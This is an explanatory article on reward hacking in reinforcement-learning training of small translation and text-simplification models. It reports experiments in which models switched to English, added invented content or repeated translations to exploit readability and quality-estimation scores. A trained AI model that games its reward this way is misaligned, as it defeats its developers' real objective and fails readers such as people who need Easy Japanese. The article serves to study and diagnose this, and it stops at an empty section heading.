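# Language switching as reward hacking: models that answer in English when rewarded for readable text in another language

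## Rewards, readability scores and output in the wrong language

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score measures how easy a text is to read but not which language it is in, a model can raise its score by writing in the wrong language. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The researchers asked a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to translate an English sentence into easily readable Japanese. After training, the model simplified the sentence but left it in English: "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology". This output scored 0.99 for Japanese readability, while a Japanese translation from a copy of the model trained by a different method scored 0.40.

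The target language is the language a task asks the model to write in, here Japanese. Text in any other language is wrong-language output, which translation researchers call off-target output. Only a few studies directly address models that switch to the wrong language because a reward favours it. Most cover translation and use models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far their results apply to larger models and other tasks.

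### How the training works

Training starts from a model that can already do the task after a fashion, and repeats the same steps many thousands of times:

1. The training software gives the model a prompt, such as a sentence and an instruction to translate it.
2. The model writes several outputs for that one prompt. They differ because the model picks each next word partly at random.
3. A scoring function turns each output into a number, the reward.
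4. The software adjusts the model so that outputs with higher rewards become more probable and outputs with lower rewards become less so.

The number of outputs sampled per prompt varies. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used eight to train translation models, while *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports sixty-four for mathematics problems. The model need not see a correct answer at any stage. The reward determines which outputs training favours, so anything the developers want but leave out of the reward has no influence.

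Step 4 needs a standard for what counts as a high reward. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to estimate the first model's expected reward, and compares each output's reward with that estimate. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs less computation because it has no second model. Most of the experiments on wrong-language output use GRPO. It subtracts the average reward of all the outputs for the same prompt from each output's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards. The result, called the advantage, makes every word in the output more probable if it is positive and less probable if it is negative, whether or not the word itself was good.

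GRPO compares each output with the others in its group, so an output that is poor or in the wrong language is still reinforced if the others score lower. When there are several rewards, standard GRPO adds them up before comparing. Ichihara and colleagues also rewarded translation quality, using BLEURT, a trained model that scores translations. BLEURT scored the English output lower than the Japanese one, at 0.57 against 0.69, but the summed rewards were 1.56 for the English and 1.09 for the Japanese. The two outputs came from separately trained models and were never compared in one group, so the sums only illustrate how the combined reward could favor English.

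Most set-ups include a KL penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Training maximises the reward minus a multiple of the distance between the model's probabilities and those of a reference model, usually the starting model. The multiple was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.01 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. Developers intend the penalty to prevent this kind of reward hacking, though some recent training omits it, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. The penalty applies to any departure from the reference model and does not single out a change of language. If the starting model already writes in the wrong language now and then, doing so more often may not move it very far from the reference model.

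### Why developers reward readable text

Readable text matters most to people who struggle with ordinary text, such as children, language learners and readers with learning disabilities. It can also be very important in an emergency. In Japan, such writing is called *yasashii Nihongo*, or Easy Japanese. In *Yasashii Nihongo*, Yoshikai traces the idea to the Great Hanshin-Awaji Earthquake of 1995, which killed and injured proportionately more foreign nationals than Japanese citizens because warnings and calls to evacuate did not adequately reach them. A writer of Easy Japanese replaces *takadai* (high ground) with *takai tokoro* (a high place) and drops most honorific forms. In July 2026 the Japanese government called for wider use of Easy Japanese.

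English is a bad substitute for Easy Japanese, even for foreign residents. Yoshikai reports that a research group led by the sociolinguist Satō Kazuyuki found that simple Japanese conveyed disaster information better than English or Chinese did. One reason, according to Osaka Prefecture's guide, is that not every foreign resident reads English or Chinese well. A model that answers a request for easy Japanese in easy English therefore fails many of the intended readers.

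The other main use of rewards for easy text is in language teaching. *Right at My Level* (2026) describes GRPO training in which one reward depends on the share of content words at or below the learner's level, alongside rewards for preserving the meaning and for coherence. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to simplify Russian texts for beginners and lower-intermediate learners. These projects show that models are being trained with rewards for easy text, but neither is evidence of a language switch.

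One of the two kinds of readability score is a formula that combines counts of features of the text. *Introducing a Readability Evaluation System for Japanese Language Education* (Hasebe and Lee, 2015) presents jReadability, the score in the opening example. Hasebe and Lee fitted its formula, which uses sentence length and the proportions of certain types of word, to 83 textbooks for learners of Japanese and to transcripts of Japan's parliament. Their model texts were about 1,000 characters each, and they warn that the score may be inaccurate for very short texts, which is a concern when scoring a single translated sentence. The documentation of a Python version, PyPI's *jReadability*, lists raw scores from 0.5 for the hardest texts to 6.5 for the easiest. A raw score of 0.99 would mean very difficult Japanese, so Ichihara and colleagues evidently rescaled the score to make values near 1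 mean easy.

The alternative is to train a model on examples of easier and harder text. Trokhymovych, Sen and Gerlach (2024), in *An Open Multilingual System for Scoring Readability of Wikipedia*, did this with TRank, which Ichihara and colleagues used for Chinese. They paired articles from English Wikipedia with articles on the same subjects from its simplified edition, and trained the model to give the harder article in each pair the higher score. All the training pairs were in English, but the underlying language model had already learned from text in more than 100 languages. In tests across 14 languages, which did not include Chinese, TRank put the two articles in the right order more than 80% of the time. Trokhymovych and colleagues wanted a single model partly so that people could compare scores between languages. That is sensible for Wikipedia but awkward in a reward, because a simple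 English sentence can be rated more readable than a difficult Chinese one even when the score works as intended.

### Scores for translation quality

A translation also has to keep the meaning of the source, and developers have two ways of measuring that automatically. Reference-based metrics compare the output with an existing human translation. BLEURT and the standard form of COMET, both trained models, work this way. Quality estimation (QE) uses only the source sentence and the output, so it is the natural choice where no human translations exist, as with many smaller languages. Some models, including MetricX and xCOMET, can work either way. MetricX estimates the severity of errors on a scale from 0 (best) to 25, so developers reverse the scale to use it as a reward, as *CAT-Translate* (2026) explains for a Japanese–English translation model.

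These scores measure meaning better than readability scores do, but they also have gaps. *CAT-Translate* reports that MetricX tolerates outputs that add an explanation to the translation. In an example from Liu and colleagues, both xCOMET and MetricX scored a Korean translation of an English sentence above a flawed Chinese one, even though the model was supposed to translate into Chinese. So adding a translation score to a readability score does not necessarily check that the output is in the right language.

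### When a wrong-language answer is reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that defeats the purpose it was designed for. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe it as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and the proxy that training optimises in its place. The two usually rise together early in training but can diverge under stronger optimisation. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The definition does not require the model to be scheming, since the update in step 4 is enough to produce the behaviour.

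Multilingual models also write in the wrong language for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. A single English answer from a trained model is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking, and so is a high rate of them unless it is compared with the same model's rate before training. The Llama model of Ichihara and colleagues failed to produce Chinese in 14.7% of its English-to-Chinese translations before training, and in 68.7% after GRPO with the readability reward. The early errors probably contributed to this increase, because training can only reinforce outputs that the model samples. If they were spread evenly across prompts, about 61% of groups of six outputs would contain at least one.

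Three signs together separate a learned switch from an ordinary language error:

- The reward rises during training.
- The share of outputs in the target language falls over the same period.
- An independent measure of quality, one that training did not optimise, also falls.

Reward rises in every successful run, so a rising reward alone is not evidence of reward hacking. If the share of target-language output falls while the reward stays flat, it is more likely that training has damaged the model, and the learning rate or the data may be at fault. Quality has to be measured independently of the reward because training can inflate any score that it optimises. The measure also has to take the language of the text into account, or it will have the same flaw as the reward. For this reason, Liu and colleagues' evaluation gave the lowest possible score to every translation that language-identification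 software placed in the wrong language.

Even when all three signs are present, the switch could still be a coincidence. A second run can reduce this doubt if it uses the same starting model and data but a reward that penalises the wrong language. If the model switched because switching raised its reward, the switching should largely disappear. Ichihara and colleagues made this comparison for Chinese and found that it did largely disappear.

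### How a reward comes to favour bad text

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) studied rewards learned from human annotations and found three ways a scoring function that works well in testing can give high marks to text that no reader would accept. They prefer the term "reward gaming" because "reward hacking" also covers systems that tamper with the reward mechanism itself, which does not happen in the cases they studied.

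Noisy annotations are one route to reward hacking. Pang and colleagues had a model complete Sudoku grids and trained the scoring function on a million examples, including 500 invalid grids that were labelled valid and all ended in 7. The scoring function was 99.3% accurate on held-out data but accepted all of a set of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. After reinforcement learning, around 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A generator that imitated the positive examples, errors included, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

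Spurious correlations can arise even when annotators make no mistakes. In a set of Chinese-to-English translations, experts reasonably marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error. A translation model trained on a reward learned from those marks added more and more ellipses, until more than three-quarters of its translations contained them.

Finally, a scoring function can fail on input unlike its training data, a problem statisticians call covariate shift, because its training did not determine what score such input should get. Pang and colleagues trained a summariser on a reward for faithfulness to the source articles. The shortest summary in the reward's training data was seven tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but more than 90% of the summariser's outputs had two tokens or fewer. BLEURT had a similar weakness with repetition. Hardly any of the human-rated translations used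 to train it were heavily repetitive, and among long sentences it scored very repetitive translations about the same as normal ones (42.7 against 42.3). As BLEURT scores rose during training, so did repetition, and even a large KL penalty did not remove the problem.

Wrong-language text may be an example of this last route. That explanation fits jReadability well, because Hasebe and Lee fitted their formula only to Japanese and it was not meant to rate English. It fits TRank less well. TRank learned to judge readability only in English, so if the model's non-Chinese output was mostly English, the Chinese text was the unfamiliar input. TRank's problem looks more like an omission, since it scores the difficulty of a text and its input does not include the instruction to write in Chinese.

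## Experiments that rewarded readable Japanese and Chinese

The main evidence that a readability reward can cause a language switch comes from Ichihara and colleagues, who first posted their experiments in September 2025. They were studying how GRPO handles several rewards at once, and they tested it on four tasks: a simple choice problem, a simulated robot arm, translation into easy text, and general instruction-following. The language switch was a side effect, which may be why they counted wrong-language outputs only for Chinese and only for one base model.

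### How the experiments worked

The researchers trained three small models of about 3 billion parameters each: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from Meta, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from Alibaba, and Sarashina2.2-3B-Instruct from the Japanese company SB Intuitions. They trained all three to translate English into Japanese. In separate runs, they trained Llama and Qwen to translate English into Chinese. The training sentences came from the 2021 to 2023 editions of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and the test sentences came from the 2024 edition.

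The reward was the plain sum of BLEURT and a readability score, which was jReadability for Japanese and TRank for Chinese. TRank gives harder text higher numbers, so the researchers reversed its sign. BLEURT compares the output with a human reference translation, so it was the only part of the reward that could penalize an English answer.

Each model generated eight outputs per prompt and trained for three epochs. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.04, the same as in *DeepSeekMath*, so the language switch happened despite a penalty of ordinary strength.

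Ichihara and colleagues compared ordinary GRPO with Dr. GRPO and their own method, MO-GRPO. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation. The full version of Dr. GRPO also changes how training treats long outputs, but the software they used omitted this change. MO-GRPO puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them, and it largely avoided the switch to English.

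The researchers mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, to judge the translations. For each test sentence, it compared the trained model's translation with the untrained model's and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers instructed it to consider accuracy, with a human translation as the reference, and how easily a child or a non-native speaker could read the result. A win rate of 50% means no overall preference.

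### English to Japanese

| Model | Training | Readability (jReadability) | BLEURT | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.67 | 0.65 | 50.0% |
| Llama | GRPO | 0.90 | 0.60 | 35.6% |
| Llama | Dr. GRPO | 0.77 | 0.63 | 42.6% |
| Qwen | None | 0.66 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Qwen | GRPO | 0.74 | 0.65 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | Dr. GRPO | 0.66 | 0.67 | 69.6% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.70 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
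| Sarashina | GRPO | 0.86 | 0.62 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | Dr. GRPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 68.4% |

Llama fits reward hacking best. GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its BLEURT score from 0.65 to 0.60. The sum of the two scores rose by 0.18, but the judge preferred the trained model's translations only 35.6% of the time.

Outputs from different stages of training suggest that the switch came early. A tenth of the way through, Llama translated the sentence from the opening example into Japanese, with a readability score of 0.33 and a BLEURT score of 0.69. By a third of the way through, it was answering in English, which tripled its readability score, and it was still doing so at the end of training. Ichihara and colleagues say that the model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. That is plausible, but they illustrate it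 with a single sentence and don't report how many of Llama's Japanese translations came out in English.

The published examples from the other two models mix languages within one text (code-switching) rather than changing completely to English. Qwen translated a caption about an exhibition but left the artwork's title, "People Swimming in the Swimming Pool", in English. Its output got the maximum readability score of 1.0, while the MO-GRPO version, which translated most of the title, scored 0.86. This is a fairly weak example of reward hacking, because human translators also sometimes leave titles in the original language, and the MO-GRPO version also contains the artist's name in Latin letters. The Qwen output has more ordinary faults too, including a garbled version of that name.

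Sarashina translated a short headline about the same artist into Japanese, then added a long note in English that described the translation as easy to understand and suitable for elementary school children. Only the one-sentence translation would be usable to a reader who needed easy Japanese. The full output still scored higher for readability than a plain Japanese translation from the MO-GRPO model (0.77 against 0.57), although its BLEURT score was much lower (0.61 against 0.77).

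Even so, the judge preferred Sarashina's translations after GRPO to those of the untrained model 66% of the time. This result fits worst with a simple account of reward hacking. The readability reward clearly hurt BLEURT, which fell from 0.66 to 0.62, while a separate run that rewarded Sarashina for BLEURT alone reached 0.70. But a good simplification will often use different words from BLEURT's reference translation, so some of the drop may come from doing what the prompt asked. The judge's instructions gave weight to readability, so it could favour genuine simplification that BLEURT penalised.

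A less favorable explanation is that notes like the one in the example swayed the judge by describing the translation as suitable for children. Ichihara and colleagues did not test this or report how many outputs had such notes. In the Sarashina experiment, GRPO most likely produced both real simplification and some exploitation of the score, with simplification having the larger effect on the judge's comparisons.

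Ichihara and colleagues attribute Llama's much more frequent switching to the readability reward, which varied more between Llama's outputs than between those of the other models and so had more influence on its training. Llama was also probably the weakest of the three at Japanese. *CAT-Translate*, by Yuu Jinnai, one of the researchers behind MO-GRPO, compares 25 models on translation from English into Japanese. An automatic judge gave this Llama model the lowest score, 1.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Sarashina scored 2.73. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that sometimes lapses into English will produce outputs with widely different readability scores. But with only three models, the experiments cannot show whether Llama switched more because of its weak Japanese or because of some other difference between the models.

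### English to Chinese

The Chinese experiment is more informative because the researchers counted how many of Llama's outputs were in the wrong language. They used langdetect, a language-identification program whose reliability is a separate question. In the table below, TRank's sign is reversed so that higher numbers mean easier text.

| Model | Training | Readability (TRank, reversed) | BLEURT | Win rate against untrained model | Non-Chinese output |
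|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 2.44 | 0.69 | 50.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama | GRPO | 2.98 | 0.62 | 33.2% | 68.7% |
| Llama | Dr. GRPO | 3.15 | 0.60 | 28.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen | None | 2.73 | 0.73 | 50.0% | not reported |
| Qwen | GRPO | 3.20 | 0.71 | 53.9% | not reported |
| Qwen | Dr. GRPO | 2.98 | 0.73 | 62.4% | not reported |

Langdetect classified 851 of the human reference translations as Chinese, and the researchers used that number as the baseline for the models. Llama produced about 125 fewer Chinese outputs than the baseline before training, about 585 fewer after GRPO and about 600 fewer after Dr. GRPO. These figures don't show which language Llama used instead.

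This experiment shows all three signs of a learned switch. The sum of the rewards rose from 3.13 to 3.60 under GRPO, the share of output in Chinese fell, and the judge came to prefer the untrained model. The switch also largely disappeared in the run with a language penalty. These results are much stronger evidence than the Japanese examples, where a reader has to infer the extent of the switch from average scores and a few sentences.

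The win rate is also an imprecise measure of whether the model used the right language. After GRPO, Llama wrote Chinese 31.3% of the time but had a win rate of 33.2%. Even if every Chinese output had beaten its rival, the judge must have given some credit to outputs that langdetect did not classify as Chinese. Some of these outputs may have tied with untrained outputs that were also in the wrong language, and langdetect may have misclassified others.

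Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, had a considerably milder effect than GRPO in Japanese, with a readability score of 0.77 for Llama instead of 0.90, but in Chinese it produced slightly more wrong-language output and had a lower win rate. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore does not cause the switch. Both methods add the rewards together first, which lets the reward that varies more dominate.

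Qwen's results contrast with Llama's. Its readability score rose by 0.47 under GRPO, close to Llama's rise of 0.54, and ended higher, yet the judge slightly preferred the trained model. The researchers did not count Qwen's non-Chinese outputs, but a model that had mostly stopped answering in Chinese would be very unlikely to get that result from the judge. A large rise in the readability score can therefore accompany either acceptable simplification or a change of language, and developers who watched only the reward could not have told Llama's run from Qwen's.

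### Larger groups and larger models

Ichihara and colleagues also varied the number of outputs the model samples for each prompt. When they increased it from two to six, readability rose from 0.77 to 0.87 and BLEURT fell from 0.67 to 0.64. This may be because a larger group is more likely to include an output in the wrong language, which training can then reinforce. At untrained Llama's error rate in Chinese, and with errors spread evenly, about 27% of pairs would contain at least one such output, compared with 61% of groups of six. But larger groups also give a better estimate of the average reward, which could make training more effective at raising any score. Without a count of output languages, it is unclear how much of the stronger trade-off between the two rewards was due to switching.

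The tests on larger models are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B showed no trade-off between readability and BLEURT, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen had shown only a small one, so the result doesn't test whether a larger model would avoid switching to English under a reward that had led a smaller one to switch.

Llama-3-8B would have been a better test, but its starting scores were already odd. Before any training it scored 0.89 for readability and 0.59 for BLEURT, almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter Llama after it had learned to exploit the reward (0.90 and 0.60). This suggests that the untrained 8-billion-parameter model often failed to write Japanese, though the researchers give no language count for it and other faults could produce similar averages. If so, the readability score had little room to rise, and a run in which the reward barely changed would give little evidence about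 whether the reward was safe. It would also mean that nobody can diagnose reward hacking from a trained model's scores without knowing its scores before training.

The researchers also trained models to translate German and Russian into English, where answering in English is correct. GRPO did about as well as MO-GRPO on these tasks, and for German both methods scored 0.76 on BLEURT and 0.72 on readability. This would be expected if GRPO's trouble came from English text outscoring text in the target language. The comparison is rough, though, because the published tables have no scores for the untrained models and label the readability score jReadability, which is a formula for Japanese.

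### The lack of a replication

These results come from one team, and no other research group appears to have published a replication. They come mostly from models with 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. They also depend on an automatic judge, and no human readers of Japanese or Chinese rated the text. Within those limits, the Chinese experiment with Llama is good evidence that a readability reward can turn an occasional error into a model's usual behaviour. It does not show how common this is, and the results for Qwen and Sarashina suggest that a complete switch is not the normal outcome.

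The closest thing to a follow-up is *CAT-Translate*, in which Jinnai used MO-GRPO, without a readability reward, to train models of 0.8 to 7 billion parameters to translate between Japanese and English. The main reward was MetricX, which Jinnai warns gives scores regardless of the output language, so a model could get the best score by returning the source text untranslated. A second reward, with a tenth of the weight, was BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference translation. An English answer shares almost nothing with a Japanese reference, so BLEU somewhat discouraged answers in the wrong language.

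Jinnai read samples of the output during training and found no sign that the models were exploiting the reward. This is reassuring about this recipe, but it is not a failed replication, because the models probably made few language errors that training could amplify. They had already been through two rounds of training on example translations, and most started from Sarashina's bilingual base models.

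### Other rewards for simpler text

Several other projects have trained models to write simpler text in languages other than English, and none of their published results indicates a language switch. However, most of them trained models to simplify text that was already in the target language, so a model would have had to translate the text to raise its score by switching to English. In Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, the prompt already contained the English text, and the model only had to leave it untranslated.

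*Right at My Level* comes closest in its languages and method. It used GRPO to train a single 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, to simplify Wikipedia articles in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its reward for suitable vocabulary relies on word lists totaling 43,786 entries, and any word missing from the lists counts as too hard. An English word in a Japanese text should therefore lower the reward, whereas with jReadability it raises the reward.

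The share of suitable words rose from 53.9% to 76.0% in Japanese and from 55.2% to 80.2% in Chinese. These figures should have fallen if the model had switched to English on a large scale. The sample outputs are also in the right languages. Coherence, as scored by two other language models, fell by less, from 88.7 to 83.1 in Japanese and from 90.2 to 83.7 in Chinese. A second model, Gemma 3 4B, gave similar results. These runs suggest that GRPO can make a small model's Japanese and Chinese easier to read without making it switch to English, at least when foreign words don't raise the readability score.

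*CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward that is less obviously protected against language switching. The researchers trained a scoring model on 1,101 texts to rate Russian texts on the CEFR scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. An 8-billion-parameter model from Yandex wrote up to seven simplifications of each source text, and the researchers used the scores to choose a good one and a bad one. They then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the better text in each pair more probable.

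For A1, most versions of the training data used the candidate with the lowest difficulty score as the good example, so a scoring model that rated English as very easy could have caused English text to be chosen. At the higher levels, text that was too easy also counted as a mistake, which limits what a model can gain by pushing the score to an extreme. DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, which prevents the cycle in GRPO where the model samples a highly rewarded error more often and training reinforces it again.

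The best Russian model reached the intended level 87% of the time, according to the scoring model. Human annotators checked 60 outputs and found that 75% matched the grammar of the target level. They also gave high marks for fluency and preserving the meaning, especially at A2 and B1. Native speakers would have noticed a widespread switch to English, but a sample of 60 could easily miss a rare one.

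The *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes translation models from the Chinese company Tencent that were also rewarded partly for readability. These models also learned through GRPO, but a language model graded each translation on several criteria, including accuracy, consistent terminology, readability and how well the text suits the culture and habits of expression of the target language. An English answer to a request for Japanese could lose marks on several of these criteria. Because the final reward combines all the grades, the results cannot isolate the effect of rewarding readability.

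The nearest parallel to the Llama result involves the length of the output rather than its language. In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) used GRPO to train IberianLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model. Their reward was based on SARI, which compares the words that a simplification keeps, adds and deletes with those in a human version. Before training, they noticed that the model often kept writing until it reached the maximum length. These outputs often scored higher on SARI than the same outputs cut short, because the extra text was likely to contain some of the words in the human version.

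As in the Chinese experiment, the untrained model already had a fault that the score favoured. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues added a length penalty before training to counter it. An output can be up to five words longer than the human version without losing any reward. Beyond that, the reward shrinks exponentially, so a 40-word output keeps less than 2% of its reward if the human version has 20 words. The share of outputs that triggered the penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5% during training. They did not train a model without the penalty, so their experiment does not show whether the fault would have spread as the wrong-language output did in Llama.

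Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues also trained one version of the model only on English sentences and tested it in Catalan. Its SARI scores rose on both tests, from 47.75 to 50.41 and from 43.31 to 44.50. If it had learned to answer in English whatever the language of the source, the scores should have dropped sharply, because the human versions were in Catalan. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning entirely in English did not pull this model away from the target language, though each version had only one training run.

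## Experiments that rewarded estimated translation quality

A model can learn to write in the wrong language even if its reward doesn't favour easy text. Two research teams trained translation models on quality estimation (QE) scores alone and saw the same switch, in more than 90% of outputs in one experiment. Like the readability scores, the QE models had no information about which language the task required.

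In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported the problem the year before Ichihara and colleagues posted their readability experiments. The 2024 study examined whether a quality estimation (QE) model could replace human judges during training.

### How a rare error spreads

He and colleagues used a method called RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning), which is simpler than GRPO. In each round, the model writes eight translations of each of 1,024 sentences, and the QE model scores them. The model is then trained to imitate the highest-scoring translation of each sentence, and the next round starts from the updated model. A wrong-language translation therefore affects training only if it scores highest of the eight, in which case the model learns from it as though it were correct.

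By a simple calculation, wrong-language translations could take over within four rounds of training. Suppose that 0.1% of the model's translations are in the wrong language, spread evenly across sentences, and that the QE model always scores them highest. Because the software chooses from eight translations of each sentence, about 0.8% of those it keeps will be in the wrong language. If the model then matched its new examples exactly, its wrong-language rate would be 0.8% after one round, 6% after two, 40% after three and 98% after four. Real training is slower, because each round moves the model only part of the way and the wrong-language translation doesn't always score highest. The growth would still be hard to notice at first and very fast later.

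He and colleagues found that translations in the wrong language or of an unsuitable length were uncommon in the early and middle stages of training, then surged. The QE models rarely gave high scores to plainly wrong translations, but training kept selecting the ones that did score highly. A developer who checked the output languages only in the early rounds could easily have concluded that the reward was safe.

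The researchers also tried minimum risk training, which adjusts the probabilities of all the sampled translations according to their scores. As with RAFT, the reward rose while translation quality fell.

### Results in twelve settings

He et al. tested every combination of three QE models, two translation models and two groups of languages. Two of the QE models are from the COMET family. COMET-QE-DA was trained on human ratings of translations, and COMET-QE-MQM was further trained on errors that annotators had marked. The third, UniTE-MUP, can score a translation with or without a reference, and they used it without one.

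The translation models were Llama 2 7B, a general-purpose model trained mostly on English, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a dedicated translation model from Meta that covers 200 languages. Before using RAFT, the researchers trained both on example translations, with 2 million examples between English and either Chinese or German, but only 200,000 between Ukrainian and either English or Czech. The table shows average BLEURT scores, which were not part of the reward.

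| Model | Languages | Before RAFT | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | English with Chinese and German | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| Llama 2 | Ukrainian with English and Czech | 58.6 | 69.6 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| NLLB | English with Chinese and German | 61.2 | 61.7 | 68.9 | 61.0 |
| NLLB | Ukrainian with English and Czech | 59.4 | 41.4 | 51.9 | 39.4 |

BLEURT rose in eight of the twelve settings and fell substantially in three, all with NLLB and the Ukrainian group. These figures understate how often training went wrong, because the researchers tested the saved version of each model that did best on separate development data, not the final one. With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, three of the four training runs had a period in which the reward rose while BLEURT fell. In two of those runs BLEURT improved first, so a developer could have stopped training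 before the decline, but in the third it fell from the start.

Llama 2 and NLLB had almost the same average score on the Ukrainian group before RAFT, but with COMET-QE-DA as the reward, one gained 11 points and the other lost 18. Average quality before training is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will learn to exploit the reward. The initial rate of wrong-language output might be a better predictor, but He and colleagues don't report it for either model.

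The table breaks down the NLLB run with COMET-QE-DA by language direction. It adds chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a human one.

| Direction | COMET before and after | BLEURT before and after | chrF before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 83.1, 85.2 | 70.2, 72.5 | 50.6, 52.1 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1, 64.7 | 62.7, 33.2 | 45.3, 10.2 |
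| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2, 70.5 | 61.5, 29.7 | 36.6, 10.2 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3, 73.8 | 43.4, 30.1 | 25.7, 10.3 |
| Average | 71.2, 73.6 | 59.4, 41.4 | 39.5, 20.7 |

He et al. found severe wrong-language errors when they read the outputs. The average COMET score still rose, even though this version of COMET compares each translation with a human reference. The researchers suggest that COMET and the COMET-based quality estimation (QE) models are similar enough to share the same weakness. If so, COMET is a poor check on training that uses one of those models as the reward.

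COMET scores fell in two of the three translation directions that collapsed, though by much less than BLEURT scores did. The average COMET score rose mainly because of Czech to Ukrainian, where COMET gained 16.5 points while BLEURT lost 13.3. A developer who checked each direction separately would have had some warning, even from COMET.

The published results don't include a count of wrong-language outputs for this run, so it is unclear how much of the collapse they caused, though it was probably a large part. When the researchers penalised outputs in the wrong language or of an unsuitable length, the same model finished with a BLEURT score of 65.9, above its starting point.

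### Training on MetricX alone

In a study published in the *Findings of ACL 2026* in July, Liu and colleagues counted the outputs. They were trying to improve translation for languages with few human translations, using only untranslated text. They started from LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a version of Llama 3 that other researchers had extended to more than 100 languages. In one comparison run, the only reward was MetricX, used without a reference translation.

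They trained the model with GRPO on 250 sentences for each of 1,016 language directions. They chose directions in which the model scored between 1 and 20 spBLEU before this training, so that the task was neither too easy nor too hard. spBLEU is a form of BLEU designed to work across many languages. The tests covered 1,414 directions, all into or out of English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese or Swahili.

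| Measure | Before training | After training on MetricX alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-language output | 7.67% | 92.43% |
| spBLEU, out of the seven languages | 15.73 | 1.47 |
| spBLEU, into the seven languages | 18.81 | 3.27 |
| Average output length, in tokens | 83.02 | 40.00 |

This switch is the most extreme in any of the experiments on rewards and output language, and it happened despite a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues don't report how the reward changed during the run, so one of the three signs of a learned switch is missing. But a run that added a language check to the same reward finished with 3.96% wrong-language output, which is strong evidence that the model switched because MetricX did not penalise output in the wrong language.

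At least two differences could explain why the switch was more complete than in the Chinese readability experiment, where wrong-language output reached 68.7%. Ichihara and colleagues' reward included BLEURT, which gave the model some incentive to stay in Chinese. Liu and colleagues used MetricX without a reference, which gave no incentive to stay in the target language. They also chose translation directions that the model handled badly, so it may have made more language errors for training to reinforce. Neither team tested these explanations, and the experiments differ in many other ways.

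The fall in length is harder to interpret. Human translations averaged 62.04 tokens, so the model went from writing too much to writing too little. Liu and colleagues treat length as a measure of added or missing content, but the switch in language could account for some of the change, because language models usually use fewer tokens for a sentence in English or another widely used language than for the same sentence in a language that was rare in their training data.

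### Other ways the models raised their scores

Switching language was one of several faults that the QE models failed to penalise. Some of the others also involve language:

- **Copying the source.** The model returns the original sentence untranslated. He and colleagues count this as wrong-language output.
- **Paraphrasing the source.** The model rewrites the sentence in its original language. Liu and colleagues call this "non-translation" and list it separately from wrong-language translation, though a language-identification program would flag both.
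- **Adding content.** Asked to translate an English sentence about the discovery of drug-resistant tuberculosis into Spanish, a model added that the bacterium resists most conventional antibiotics and needs special drugs.
- **Leaving content out.** The translation omits part of the source.
- **Repeating the translation.** The model writes its translation twice, so that the second copy can pass for a human reference.

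Adding content can raise the score more than changing the language. In an example from He and colleagues, the source was a short Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky. COMET-QE-DA gave a correct English translation 2.84 and a version with five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, 5.60. A German translation of the heading also scored lower than the version with the invented rules.

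Repeating the translation exploits the fact that MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference. When there is a reference, MetricX receives it in the same block of text as the source and the translation. Liu and colleagues think that MetricX therefore treats the repeated translation as a reference and finds a perfect match. In a preliminary experiment, a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned to repeat the translation in all of its outputs. The researchers did not see this in Qwen3-8B or LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca.

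A language check would miss this trick when the output is entirely in the target language, and it would also miss invented content in a translation. When Liu and colleagues added only a language check to MetricX, the model largely stopped switching languages, but its translations were still too long and its spBLEU scores were lower than before training.

### Which languages the models switched to

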